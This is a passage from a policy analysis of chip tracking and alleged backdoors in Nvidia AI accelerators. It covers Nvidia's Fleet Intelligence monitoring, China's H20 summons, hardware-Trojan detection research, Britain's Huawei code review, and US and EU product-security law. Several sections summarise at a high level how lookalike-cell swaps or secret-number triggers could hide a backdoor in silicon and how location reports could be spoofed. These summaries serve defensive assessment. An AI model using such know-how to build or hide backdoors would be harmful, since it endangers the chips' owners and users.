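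Avellar and Grunewald also recommend reserving on-site visits for high-risk exports, because the visits work well but take a lot of labour. They also consider video inspections, in which an auditor directs someone at the site to walk around with a camera. These cost less, but the person with the camera can stage the scene or use AI to fake the footage. They expect that any method can be evaded, but think one is worth having if it makes smuggling more expensive.

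Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale, because chips sit inside servers that are often part of opaque or many-layered infrastructure. It also argues that a chip's location means little by itself, since a GPU in Singapore might serve an American company's regional cloud or train models for an intermediary with ties to China. The objection about who uses the chip is correct, and BIS's rule on remote access addresses that gap. The objection about scale is weaker, because a timing check measures the chip's distance without mapping the infrastructure around it, though nobody has yet run one across millions of chips whose owners might want to cheat.

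### What Nvidia said it could build

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, confirmed on the day Reber published his post that officials were exploring ways to track chips better and were discussing "software or physical changes you could make to the chips themselves", according to the Taipei Times (2025). People already disagreed about whether Nvidia could make such changes. Foster had told Reuters in May 2025 that much of the technology was built into Nvidia's chips, and independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed.

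In 2025, Nvidia told congressional staff that locating its chips could not be done, that it would take entirely new technology, and that smugglers could easily spoof the result, according to former staffers who spoke to the news site Semafor. Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026) relays their account. Nvidia's lobbyists also warned that tracking would create security holes. One former staffer said a committee spent six months correcting what Nvidia had told other offices.

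Foster, however, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had readily told him in private that they could track its chips. He had not asked them why Nvidia did not adopt such tools voluntarily, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed his account. The magazine had approached the company in early October, but it avoided the question and sent a statement that governments and the media had found only insignificant diversion. That is an argument that tracking is unnecessary, which leaves open whether it is possible.

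Both accounts come from people who wanted the bill to pass or had worked on it, and nobody has produced a supporting document. Both might be accurate if Nvidia's people had different systems in mind. It is fairly easy to estimate which country a cooperative customer's chip is in, but hard to build a check that a determined smuggler can't evade. The warning about spoofing is reasonable for a check that relies on internet addresses, but less so for one that times the chip's replies, because an owner can delay a reply but can't speed it up.

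The claim about entirely new technology is harder to defend. Nvidia had privately shown its own location feature by December 2025, according to the Reuters story *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips*. The feature used security functions already in the GPUs, and an Nvidia official expected it to be about as accurate as other internet-based services. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop". The fund was responding to a letter from trade associations that asked for validation "at a global deployment scale" before any mandate. It objected that validating the technology at that scale would require deploying it first.

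### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia introduced its monitoring software, later known as Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as an optional tool for companies that run large numbers of GPUs. A customer installs an agent, a small program that runs in the background on its servers, and the agent sends readings to a dashboard that Nvidia hosts. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, lists what the dashboard shows:

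- how busy each GPU is, and how much it uses its memory and its links to other GPUs;
- power use, including brief spikes;
- heat and airflow problems;
- whether servers run the same driver versions and settings;
- where each GPU is physically located.

Nvidia said the software could not disable a GPU or change its behaviour, and that customers could audit the agent because its code was open. Open code answers the complaint about secrecy better than anything in Reber's post. Jacobs thought the tool would do little against smuggling because operators could decline to use it.

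The software became generally available in May 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the agent can only read data and that it supports three generations of Nvidia chips. It adds cryptographic attestation for the newer two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but not for Hopper, which includes the H100. An operator of H100s could presumably alter what the agent reports, since the agent runs on the operator's server and the chip provides no proof that the data is genuine.

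Press accounts differ on how much Nvidia can see. Jacobs writes that Nvidia can see if its chips turn up in regions where they are not permitted. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer who uses the software. The readings do go to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. A foreign customer worried about the US government would probably care less about Nvidia's internal access rules than about an American company holding the data, because American courts and agencies can demand it.

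In November 2026 Nvidia began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol in Fleet Intelligence to become official partners, according to people familiar with the terms. Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips, so a company could refuse but would be at a disadvantage in competing for supply. Enrolment remained voluntary for everyone else.

On 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to neoclouds outside the United States. Its announcement describes Fleet Intelligence as a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Nvidia also said it would continue its own visits to customers' sites after delivery.

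The press sometimes overstated the change. The headline on *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) called it "hardware-level" tracking, but Fleet Intelligence is software that the operator installs. Nvidia did not say when the duty would begin, how an audit would confirm a location, or what would happen to a company that refused.

Nvidia said that Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. A month earlier, a spokesperson had said that there were tens of millions of Nvidia GPUs in approved countries. That figure may include gaming cards, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the software covered around half a percent of them or less. Megaspeed alone reportedly imported more GPUs than the software covered a year after its launch.

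The requirement covers only one of the two smuggling routes that Grunewald and Fist modelled. A front company posing as a cloud provider would now have to account for its chips, and Nvidia could compare the number of chips reporting with the number it had sold. A shell company that buys a few servers from a reseller would not have to install the software, because it is not a neocloud. In November, after Foster's interview, Ynet reported that Nvidia would not say whether the software could find chips that smugglers had taken to China. Chips that are no longer in the cloud services market almost certainly don't run it.

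### Whether a condition of sale leaves room for consent

In August 2025 Reber defended Nvidia's own software as open, transparent, and run with the user's knowledge and consent. Fleet Intelligence ran with users' knowledge and consent while it was optional, but it is debatable whether the compulsory version still does.

It can be argued that the requirement is consistent with Nvidia's denial of spyware because buyers know about it and agree to it. Nvidia announced it publicly, the agent's code is open, and neoclouds have lawyers and engineers who can read both the contract and the code. A buyer who accepts a condition of sale has consented to it in the ordinary commercial sense, just as a company that leases a machine accepts the maker's inspections. Nobody has to buy from Nvidia, since AMD and others also sell accelerators. BIS could also ask an exporter or a foreign data centre for this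 kind of information during an audit, and the software may cost the operator less than a visit from inspectors.

The case for answering no depends on whether a customer can refuse. Nvidia dominates the market, and a neocloud whose customers wrote their programs for its chips can't switch suppliers without losing many of those customers. If a company can't realistically withhold its agreement, its consent is weak, like the office worker's. Companies that bought their chips before November 2026 are in a worse position, because the terms they agreed to did not include the software. Nvidia has not explained whether the duty applies to chips they already own. If it does, Nvidia would presumably enforce it by withholding future sales or support.

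The agent's purpose has also changed. A company that installed it in early 2026 agreed to do so to help its own engineers find overheating servers. The same readings may now help an American agency decide whether the company has broken the law. If the company stops using the agent, it will no longer be a customer in good standing.

There is little in either answer about the people who rent the chips. A neocloud's customers are the users in the everyday sense, because they run the programs. The agent doesn't need to read their data or models, but it records how busy the GPUs are and when, which can reveal that a tenant has begun a large training run. Nvidia's requirement binds the neocloud, and whether a tenant knows about the monitoring depends on the neocloud's own contracts. If they don't mention it, the tenant neither knows about the monitoring nor has consented to it, so the software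 fits the definition of spyware from the tenant's side, even though it is fully disclosed to the chip's owner.

Fleet Intelligence is no longer the opt-in tool that Nvidia launched in December 2025. The neocloud itself clearly knows about the compulsory version and, at least for new purchases, legally consents to it. Nvidia can still say that its products contain no spyware for the reason Reber gave, that the user knows and consents, but a neocloud now gives that consent by accepting the terms of a sale.

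### Trackers that the maker did not install

Location tracking can also happen without the maker's involvement. In August 2025, news reports alleged that American authorities had hidden tracking devices in some shipments of AI chips at risk of reaching China. According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. authorities allegedly placed secret tracking devices in AI chip shipments*, the shipments came from Dell and Super Micro and contained Nvidia and AMD chips, and the trackers were in the packaging and in some of the servers.

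Companies often track valuable freight in transit, but a tracker that a government hides inside a server works only if the owner does not know about it. Such trackers are much closer to spyware than anything Nvidia has announced, although they were meant to follow a suspected crime and they report where a server is rather than what anyone does with it.

Nvidia replied to proposals for tracking devices by saying that it does not install secret ones in its products. That is consistent with all of this, because the authorities allegedly installed the devices in other companies' boxes and servers. AMD and the server builders could truthfully have said the same. Chip makers' pledges don't assure a buyer that nobody added anything to a server between the factory and the data centre. The buyer would have to open the server to find out.

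## Checking whether a denial is true

Anyone who opens a server can find a tracking device, but a hidden function inside a processor is much harder to find. It might be in firmware that the maker releases only as machine code, or among billions of transistors too small for an ordinary microscope. Finding a backdoor settles the question, as it did when researchers found the altered number in Juniper's firewalls. A search that finds nothing shows only that any hidden function was somewhere else or didn't respond to the tests.

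A designer can also make a hidden function wait for a trigger. For example, a chip could give control only to someone who sent it one particular 128-bit number. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ such numbers, so a tester trying a billion a second would need roughly 10²² years to try them all. The chip would seem normal in any practical test. Evidence can make Nvidia's denial more or less believable, but nobody can prove it by testing chips from the outside.

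### The case against the H20

The Cyberspace Administration of China gave two reasons for summoning Nvidia on 31 July 2025, according to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025). It said that American legislators had called for location features in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Congress had not passed the legislators' bill, and the experts' claim was about what Nvidia was able to build. The regulator did not name the experts, describe a test of an H20 or identify a customer whose chip had misbehaved.

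Chinese officials could examine the H20 because Nvidia had sold it in China until Washington restricted it in April 2025. They may have found something and kept it secret to protect their methods. But China would have had strong reasons to publish proof of a remote off switch in an American chip, so the lack of published evidence modestly supports Nvidia's denial.

The regulator was nearly right about location tracking. By December Nvidia was privately demonstrating a location feature. TRT World reported that the company expected to offer it first on its newer Blackwell chips and was still exploring support for Hopper, the generation that includes the H20. This supports the claim that Nvidia could build such a feature, but not that the H20s already in China had one.

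The regulator cited three laws without saying which provisions it had in mind:

- The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, forbids suppliers of network products to install malicious programs. It also requires them to fix and report security flaws, and to tell users and get their consent if a product collects their information.
- The Data Security Law of 2021 governs how organisations protect data. It bars them from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval.
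- The Personal Information Protection Law, also of 2021, protects information about identifiable people.

A secret shutdown or tracking function would most naturally fall under the first of these laws. A chip's location is not normally personal information, so the third law would matter only if the function also exposed users' data. The Cybersecurity Law's rule on collecting information resembles Reber's standard of knowledge and consent. A location check that Nvidia disclosed and customers accepted might satisfy that rule, though Chinese officials could still object on national security grounds.

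The same law provides for a national security review when operators of critical infrastructure buy products that might endanger the state. The regulator used such a review against Micron's memory chips in 2023. It summoned Nvidia instead, which is a milder step because officials can question a company without having to reach a formal finding.

On the day of the summons, Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors, and Reber's post followed five days later. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* translates the complaint as being about "vulnerabilities and backdoors", but Nvidia denied only the backdoors. It could hardly have denied vulnerabilities, because it regularly publishes fixes for flaws in its products.

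China's regulator put the burden of proof on Nvidia, telling it to submit "relevant proof materials", according to a Xinhua report carried in China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). The next day People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, ran a commentary saying Nvidia had to provide convincing proof of security before Chinese users could trust it again. Neither Nvidia nor the regulator appears to have published what the company submitted. Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of China's industry ministry, was more careful. He defended the summons but spoke of what would follow if the chips really had backdoor risks, according to CTILS's *Experts* (2025). On 10 August an account linked to the state broadcaster declared the H20 unsafe and said a hardware backdoor could allow remote shutdown, but it offered no test results.

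### Instructions to Chinese buyers

Before the technical question was answered, Chinese officials spent several weeks that summer sending companies notices that discouraged use of the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The guidance was strongest for government or national security work, whether by state enterprises or private companies. In September the internet regulator reportedly told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China, and to cancel their orders. Quartz's *China is banning its tech firms from buying Nvidia's chips* described this as part of an effort to rely less on American technology. Huang said he was disappointed, but that the two countries had "larger agendas to work out".

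It is hard to tell how far security concerns drove these decisions. The stricter guidance for government work fits a fear of backdoors, but the later order covered a different chip and ordinary internet companies, which better fits a policy of protecting Chinese chip makers. Chen (2025), in *For Nvidia*, also points to the timing of the summons, which came days after trade talks in Stockholm and two weeks after Washington had reversed its ban on the H20. Officials could have had both motives, and a regulator that wants to steer buyers towards Huawei has little reason to clear Nvidia.

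In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a more powerful relative of the H20, to approved Chinese customers. BIS's rule of January 2026 required independent testing in the United States to verify the chips' performance and security, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Chips made in Taiwan therefore had to pass through the United States on their way to China. An American test might satisfy BIS, but it would do little to reassure a Chinese buyer worried about American interference, who would see the detour as another opportunity to tamper with the chips.

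By November 2026 the United States had approved ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, but Beijing was withholding permission for large-scale imports. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, while several big internet companies had each received about 10,000. On 17 November Colette Kress, who had become Nvidia's interim chief executive when Huang resigned the week before, said the company was no longer shipping its licensed Hopper chips to China. She gave no reason. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reported that sales of those chips to China had come to $2.4 billion in the previous quarter, about 2% of Nvidia's revenue.

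Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* attributes Beijing's restrictions to a wish to depend less on American technology and mentions no finding about backdoors. Sixteen months after the summons, the regulator had not published proof of its suspicion or publicly withdrawn it.

### Reading and running the software

An independent reviewer would probably start with the source code, the human-readable form of a program. Nvidia has published the source code for only part of its Linux driver and the Fleet Intelligence agent. It keeps the CUDA driver library, the circuit design and the firmware closed, and the firmware is where code that stops the chip from starting would most naturally go.

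Even with access to the source code, a reviewer would have to confirm that Nvidia compiled that same code into the file it ships, and recognise a backdoor that may look like an ordinary mistake. Dual EC was a published standard, and cryptographers could see its weakness, but only whoever picked its constant Q could know whether anyone held the key.

Without the source code, specialists can take the compiled firmware apart, as Positive Technologies did when it found the undocumented setting in Intel's Management Engine. The work is slow and has to be at least partly repeated for each release. Testers can also run the chip and watch what it does. An H20 has no network connection of its own, so anything it sent to Nvidia would have to leave through the server and the data centre's network, where the owner can record the traffic. Encryption might hide a message's contents, but the owner would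 still see that something was sent and where it was going.

An owner can run the chips in a data centre with no outside connection, which prevents spyware from sending data out and a kill switch from receiving a remote command. Isolation gives less protection against a trigger hidden in something the owner brings in, such as a file or a firmware update. Testers can also set the server's clock forward to look for a function that starts on a certain date, although this fails if the chip keeps its own time.

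Remote attestation shows only whether a chip is running the firmware that Nvidia released. As the chip starts, it computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of each piece of firmware it loads, and signs the results. The checker verifies the signature and compares the hashes with Nvidia's reference values. If someone had changed a single byte after release, the hashes would not match. But if Nvidia had put a backdoor into the official release, its reference values would match the backdoored firmware and the chip would pass. Attestation would have missed the Juniper backdoor too, because customers were running exactly what Juniper had shipped.

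Attestation proves that a chip is running the maker's firmware, but the customer still has to trust the maker that the firmware is harmless. It would be more useful if an outside reviewer examined a release and published its fingerprint, because any owner could then check that a chip was running that release.

### Comparing a chip with its design

None of these checks can detect a function built into the circuits. The usual worry is a hardware Trojan, a malicious change to a chip's circuits during design or manufacture. *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, is the best-known practical search for such changes in real chips. It was released in 2022 and presented at a security conference in 2023. The study used four chips that Moos had designed for his doctorate, one from each of four manufacturing generations, from 90 nanometres down to 28, where a smaller number means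 smaller circuits.

These chips consist largely of standard cells, small ready-made blocks that each do one logical operation, with empty filler cells in the gaps. A red team made ten changes for each chip, either putting a logic cell in place of filler or replacing one logic cell with another. It couldn't alter finished chips, so it altered the design files, which creates the same kind of mismatch between chip and design. A blue team had to find the changes without knowing what or where they were.

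The blue team ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip until the bottom layer was visible, then photographed that layer with a scanning electron microscope. Software lined the pictures up with the design and checked every cell. It checked for added cells by looking for vias, the tiny vertical connections that filler cells lack. It checked for replaced cells by comparing each cell with a reference picture of the type it was supposed to be.

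| Manufacturing generation | Cells on the chip | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | Unaltered cells wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells. The three it missed were all replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. Dust and debris caused 161 of the false alarms, and a single hair can cover a whole row of cells on a chip this small, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023). The team expected a clean room and a better microscope to help.

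Better pictures may not be enough, though. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reused the same images to find which cells look alike. They averaged many pictures of each type of cell to remove noise, then compared the via positions in cells of the same width that do different jobs. Five pairs had identical patterns on the 28-nanometre chip, as did one pair on each of the 90- and 40-nanometre chips. In many of the closest pairs, one cell gives the opposite output to the other, so swapping them can reverse a decision.

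To show the danger, researchers swapped lookalike cells in the circuit that a small open-source processor uses to decide whether a program has permission to do something. Two swaps in a 28-nanometre version of the design, or three in a 65-nanometre one, made the processor treat every program as fully privileged. They tested this in simulation and did not manufacture the chip. They acknowledge that electrical tests or more expensive imaging might reveal the swaps, and recommend that designers avoid the lookalike pairs in products that need high security.

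Checking an AI accelerator this way would be much harder. The blue team needed about 36 hours to photograph less than one square millimetre of the 28-nanometre chip. The H100 measures 814 square millimetres, so one microscope working at that speed would take about three and a half years, and the H100's much smaller circuits would need higher magnification. A government could buy more microscopes, but people would still have to check the false alarms, which would number about 245,000 for a chip with a billion cells at the 28-nanometre chip's error rate.

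The method also destroys the chip, so a buyer can check only a sample and not the chips in use. One sample may be enough if an attacker altered the masks, the stencils used to print every chip of a model. A sample is much less useful if the attacker altered only the batch that went to a particular customer.

The main problem for someone testing Nvidia's denial, more than cost, is that both studies assume the maker's design is honest and look for changes that someone else made afterwards, at the factory or in transit. Their methods would help Nvidia find out whether its Taiwanese manufacturer had tampered with a chip. But if Nvidia had put a kill switch in its own design, the chip would match the design. To find it, a reviewer would have to read and understand the design, which Nvidia would first have to hand over.

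### Britain's review of Huawei's code

Huawei handed over its source code for what is probably the best-documented outside examination of a maker whose customers suspected backdoors. In 2010, under an arrangement with the British government, it opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, to examine the equipment it sold to British telecoms companies.

Huawei owned the centre, but the government had a great deal of control over it. Staff needed the level of security clearance that British intelligence agencies require. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, decided which products they examined. From 2014 an oversight board supervised the work, with the head of the NCSC as chairman and a senior Huawei executive as deputy. Each year the accountants Ernst & Young audited whether the centre could work independently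 of Huawei's headquarters and found only minor problems.

In its early years the HCSEC Oversight Board was satisfied. Its *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) concluded that the centre had met its obligations to provide assurance that risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". The following year the board lowered this to "only limited assurance", and its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) explained why at length.

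The centre completed 39 product evaluations in 2018 and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators. Many were basic and serious. One version of the software for a 4G base station contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different versions. A later release cut this to six copies but still contained code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006. In places, programmers had redefined the name of a safe memory function so that it called an unsafe one, which made the code appear at a glance to follow Huawei's own rules.

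More basically, the centre could not tell whether it was reading the right code. Engineers build the file that runs on a device, called a binary, from source code. If reviewers can repeat the build and get an equivalent binary, they know that the original binary came from that source code. The centre tried this with four products but had trouble because Huawei's build process was disorderly. Virtual machines contained leftovers from earlier builds, and some tools could give different results from the same input. Until Huawei fixed this, the board could not be confident that the code the centre examined was the code running in British networks.

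This was one reason the assurance could only be limited. Another was that Huawei's teams worked so inconsistently that a finding about one product was weak evidence about another. The NCSC had also seen no credible plan to fix the problems. Even the limited assurance depended on the centre's detailed knowledge of equipment already installed in Britain, and the NCSC expected to find new problems in products the centre had not yet examined.

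The NCSC said that it did not believe the defects were a result of interference by the Chinese state. Huawei's rotating chairman, Guo Ping, made a much stronger claim, that the report attested that "Huawei's equipment has no backdoors" (Huawei, 2019). The report contains no such statement. The NCSC gave an opinion only about the cause of the defects that the centre had found, and the centre couldn't rule out others because it couldn't match source code to binaries. Guo's complaint that the centre examined only Huawei was more justified. Without a similar review of its competitors, nobody could say how much worse its code was than theirs.

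Huawei improved slowly under this pressure. In 2020 it supplied eight product builds whose source code the centre could link to the shipped binaries, and it fixed all the vulnerabilities the centre reported, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021). The board still saw no overall improvement in the quality of the software.

By then American sanctions had forced Huawei to change its supply of components. In July 2020 the NCSC advised operators to stop buying certain products, because it feared that neither it nor the centre could provide enough assurance about them. Ten years of experience with Huawei's equipment did not carry over to a redesigned product. Nvidia releases new chips and firmware much more often than telecoms companies replace base stations.

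### What a review could add to Nvidia's word

A similar review of Nvidia's firmware would be easier in some ways. Reviewers could read the source at a secure site, build it themselves and confirm that the result matched Nvidia's official release. Attestation could then show that a given chip in a data centre was running that release, whereas Huawei's reviewers had no comparable check built into a chip. Nvidia would have to open each new release to reviewers, and customers could wait for the review before updating.

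Such a review would find some hidden features more easily than others. Reviewers would have a good chance of spotting code that sends out a chip's location, because the code has to produce a message. A remote kill switch has to receive a command, and owners could test for one by isolating the machine. A backdoor that opens to a secret number is the hardest to find, particularly in the silicon. Customers could therefore reasonably trust a reviewed denial of spyware more than a reviewed denial of backdoors.

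Choosing who does the reviewing would be harder. Britain could insist on choosing the products and vetting the staff because Huawei wanted access to the British market. Beijing has some of the same power over Nvidia, but Nvidia would have to show its most valuable code to a government that is trying to build up its competitors. Reviewers would also learn of flaws before Nvidia had fixed them. The British centre found several hundred in a year, and flaws in Nvidia's firmware would affect American data centres and hospitals too. American officials would have good reason to object, and China would have little reason to accept a laboratory that Washington had approved. A laboratory in a third country, with staff both governments accept, might work technically, but neither government has shown much interest in one.

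Nvidia could still, without Beijing's cooperation, let independent specialists rebuild its firmware and publish whether their version matched the official one. This would test the assumption behind Reber's denial that Nvidia knows exactly what it ships. The NCSC had limited confidence that Huawei understood the contents of any given build, and Juniper reassured its customers about software that an intruder had already changed. A matching rebuild would not show that Nvidia's firmware is harmless, but it would make it much less likely that Nvidia was honestly mistaken about what the firmware contains.

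## Legal force of a pledge and existing product-security law

If someone found a backdoor in one of Nvidia's chips, the company could have broken American laws on false statements in advertising, securities and sales, though none of these laws deals specifically with corporate pledges. They all work better against a false statement about a chip already sold than against a broken promise about a future one.

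### Deceptive statements to customers

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce. Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, can enforce it, though states have similar laws. The FTC must show that a company's claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers and mattered to their choices. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, so an honest mistake like Juniper's assurance about Dual EC could count as deceptive.

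The FTC also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. It could therefore challenge Reber's denial without finding a backdoor, by asking what Nvidia had checked before he published it. Unlike outsiders, the FTC can demand internal documents.

The FTC's case against Zoom, the video-meeting company, was close to a dispute about a backdoor. Zoom had advertised end-to-end encryption, in which only the people in a meeting hold the keys. In November 2020 the FTC alleged that Zoom kept keys that could have let it access customers' meetings. Zoom settled without admitting this, and the FTC's final order, issued in February 2021, bars the company from misrepresenting its security and requires regular outside assessments. The order included no fine, and two of the five commissioners dissented. A first violation of Section 5 often leads to an order like this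 one, with fines only if the company later breaks it.

Section 5 can also apply to a broken promise. In 2000 the FTC sued Toysmart, a failed online toy shop that had promised never to share its customers' personal information and then offered its customer list for sale. But Toysmart was breaking a promise to people whose data it already held. Someone who buys an Nvidia chip in 2030 would have little basis for a complaint if Nvidia had clearly announced a change of policy by then.

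Section 5 of the FTC Act also protects Chinese customers, because it covers deceptive conduct in the United States that affects buyers abroad. However, Chinese officials fear a backdoor built at the American government's request, and the FTC is part of that government. Congress could also protect the company. In 2008 it gave telephone companies immunity from their customers' lawsuits over help with warrantless surveillance.

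### Misleading investors

American securities law forbids materially false statements in connection with the purchase or sale of shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can sue under the main anti-fraud rule, and so can investors who lost money when the truth came out. Either must prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Customers who own no shares can't sue under this law.

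A statement written for customers can also mislead investors. In 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds, a software company whose updates Russian hackers had compromised, partly over a security statement on its website. In July 2024 a federal judge in New York let that claim proceed because the SEC had plausibly alleged that the company knew its access controls and passwords were much worse than the statement suggested. He dismissed the claims about press releases, blog posts and podcasts as too general for investors to rely on. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether SolarWinds had committed fraud.

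Reber's denial is also in a blog post, but a court would find it harder to dismiss as vague, because a chip either has a kill switch or doesn't. His "never will be" carries much less legal risk for Nvidia, because American law protects companies from investors' lawsuits over many forward-looking statements unless the speaker knew they were false. An investor would probably have to show that Nvidia was already planning a backdoor when Reber wrote the post.

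### Contracts and warranties

Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every American state has adopted for sales of goods, a seller's factual claim about a product can be an express warranty even if the seller never uses the word "warranty". A buyer who sues must show that the claim was part of the basis of the bargain and that the product did not match it, but need not prove that the seller lied.

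"No backdoors" is specific enough to be a warranty, but a large buyer's contract usually says that the written terms are the whole agreement, so the buyer would find it hard to rely on an earlier blog post. The contract may also limit damages to the price of the chips. Many buyers get their chips from server builders and have no contract with Nvidia, and American states differ on whether such a buyer can enforce a maker's public claims. A claim also normally expires four years after delivery, even if the buyer did not know about the defect, and the altered code in Juniper's firewalls went undetected for more than three years.

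A warranty covers only the goods sold, so it gives the buyer no rights over later models. A buyer who wants protection for future chips or firmware has to negotiate it. A useful clause would define the forbidden functions, cover updates, and require the maker to give notice and a refund if a government orders it to add such a function. Cloud companies that order billions of dollars' worth of accelerators might get such a clause, but a company that buys a few servers from a reseller almost certainly would not.

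### When a later law contradicts the pledge

A company can't use its own promise as a defence against a statute. Otherwise any company could exempt itself from regulation by promising its customers not to comply. The Uniform Commercial Code also generally excuses a seller who fails to deliver because it complied in good faith with a government regulation. Nvidia would still have to stop repeating its denial once it was no longer true, or it would be making a new false statement.

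A company can lobby against a proposed law, as Nvidia did over location checks, and challenge it in court if it passes. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Slams Backdoor In Scathing Dismissal Of AI Chip Kill Switches* compared Reber's post with Apple's 2016 dispute with the FBI, in which a court ordered Apple to write software to help unlock an iPhone after a mass shooting in San Bernardino. Apple contested the order, and the government withdrew its request after finding another way in. But the order rested on a general statute from 1789, and Apple argued that Congress had never authorised anything like it. Nvidia could not make that argument against a law that expressly required a location check. Challenging a BIS rule is also difficult because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from ordinary judicial review.

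A company ordered to give a government access to its product often finds it easier to redesign the product than to win in court. In February 2025, after press reports that the British government had secretly ordered Apple to give it access to encrypted backups, Apple stopped offering its strongest backup encryption to new users in Britain. Apple repeated that it had never built a backdoor into its products and "never will", but it kept that promise by giving British customers less protection. British law forbids companies to reveal such orders, so customers can't always expect a maker to tell them that a government has demanded access.

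A company can also leave a market, though giving up exports would cost Nvidia far more than its recent withdrawal of one family of chips from China. Nvidia would still be subject to American law if it left China, because it is an American company.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

"Established law wisely requires companies to fix vulnerabilities — not create them," Reber wrote in Nvidia's post, without naming a law. The United States has no general statute that requires makers of commercial hardware to fix vulnerabilities, though the FTC has acted against some companies with poor security. China's Cybersecurity Law contained such a duty, and the European Union had adopted one too, but makers did not yet have to comply with the EU's.

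The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), covers hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect, directly or indirectly, to another device or a network. Components sold separately count, so an accelerator that plugs into a server is covered. Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* explains that the Act applies to makers outside the EU and does not exempt small ones. It also treats hardware and the same maker's software for it as one product, even if customers download the software separately. On that reading, the maker has to secure an accelerator's firmware and driver too.

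The Act excludes products made solely for national security or defence, and those that EU rules on medical devices, cars or aviation already cover. Renting out accelerators is a cloud service, which generally falls under a separate directive. A data centre in Frankfurt that buys H200s is therefore buying a product the Act covers, but tenants who rent those chips are not. The Act also does not apply to chips in a Malaysian data centre, even if the tenants are European.

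The security requirements do not use the words "backdoor", "kill switch" or "spyware", but several of them bear on the same functions:

- The product must protect against unauthorised access, and the maker must limit the ways in which an attacker could reach it.
- It must protect programs, commands and settings from changes that the user has not authorised, and keep its basic functions available.
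- It may process only the data it needs for its intended purpose.

A secret password would break the first requirement, and a hidden remote shutdown would probably break the second. The third is weaker against spyware because the Act defines a product's intended purpose partly by what the maker writes in its instructions and sales material. If Nvidia documented location reporting as one of a chip's purposes, it could argue that the chip needs location data. How the requirements apply also depends on the maker's own risk assessment, and a maker can leave one out if it justifies this in its technical documentation.

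The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, whether or not the weakness is deliberate. Makers may not sell a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities. After the sale they must fix new ones without delay, normally for at least five years, and provide the security updates free. They must also publish information about the flaws they fix. Where technically feasible, they must issue security updates separately from updates that add functions. A customer who suspected that an update added an unwanted location check could then refuse it and still install the security fixes.

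Most of these duties begin on 11 December 2027. Products put on the EU market before then are exempt from them unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Under the Act, a substantial modification includes a change to the intended purpose, so a firmware update that turned an old accelerator into a device for proving its location might bring that chip under the full rules.

### The reporting duties that began in September 2026

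Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, and severe incidents that affect a product's security. Under the timetable on the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report on an exploited vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, and the final report on a severe incident is due within a month of the fuller notification. Reports go through a single platform to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the maker must also inform affected users.

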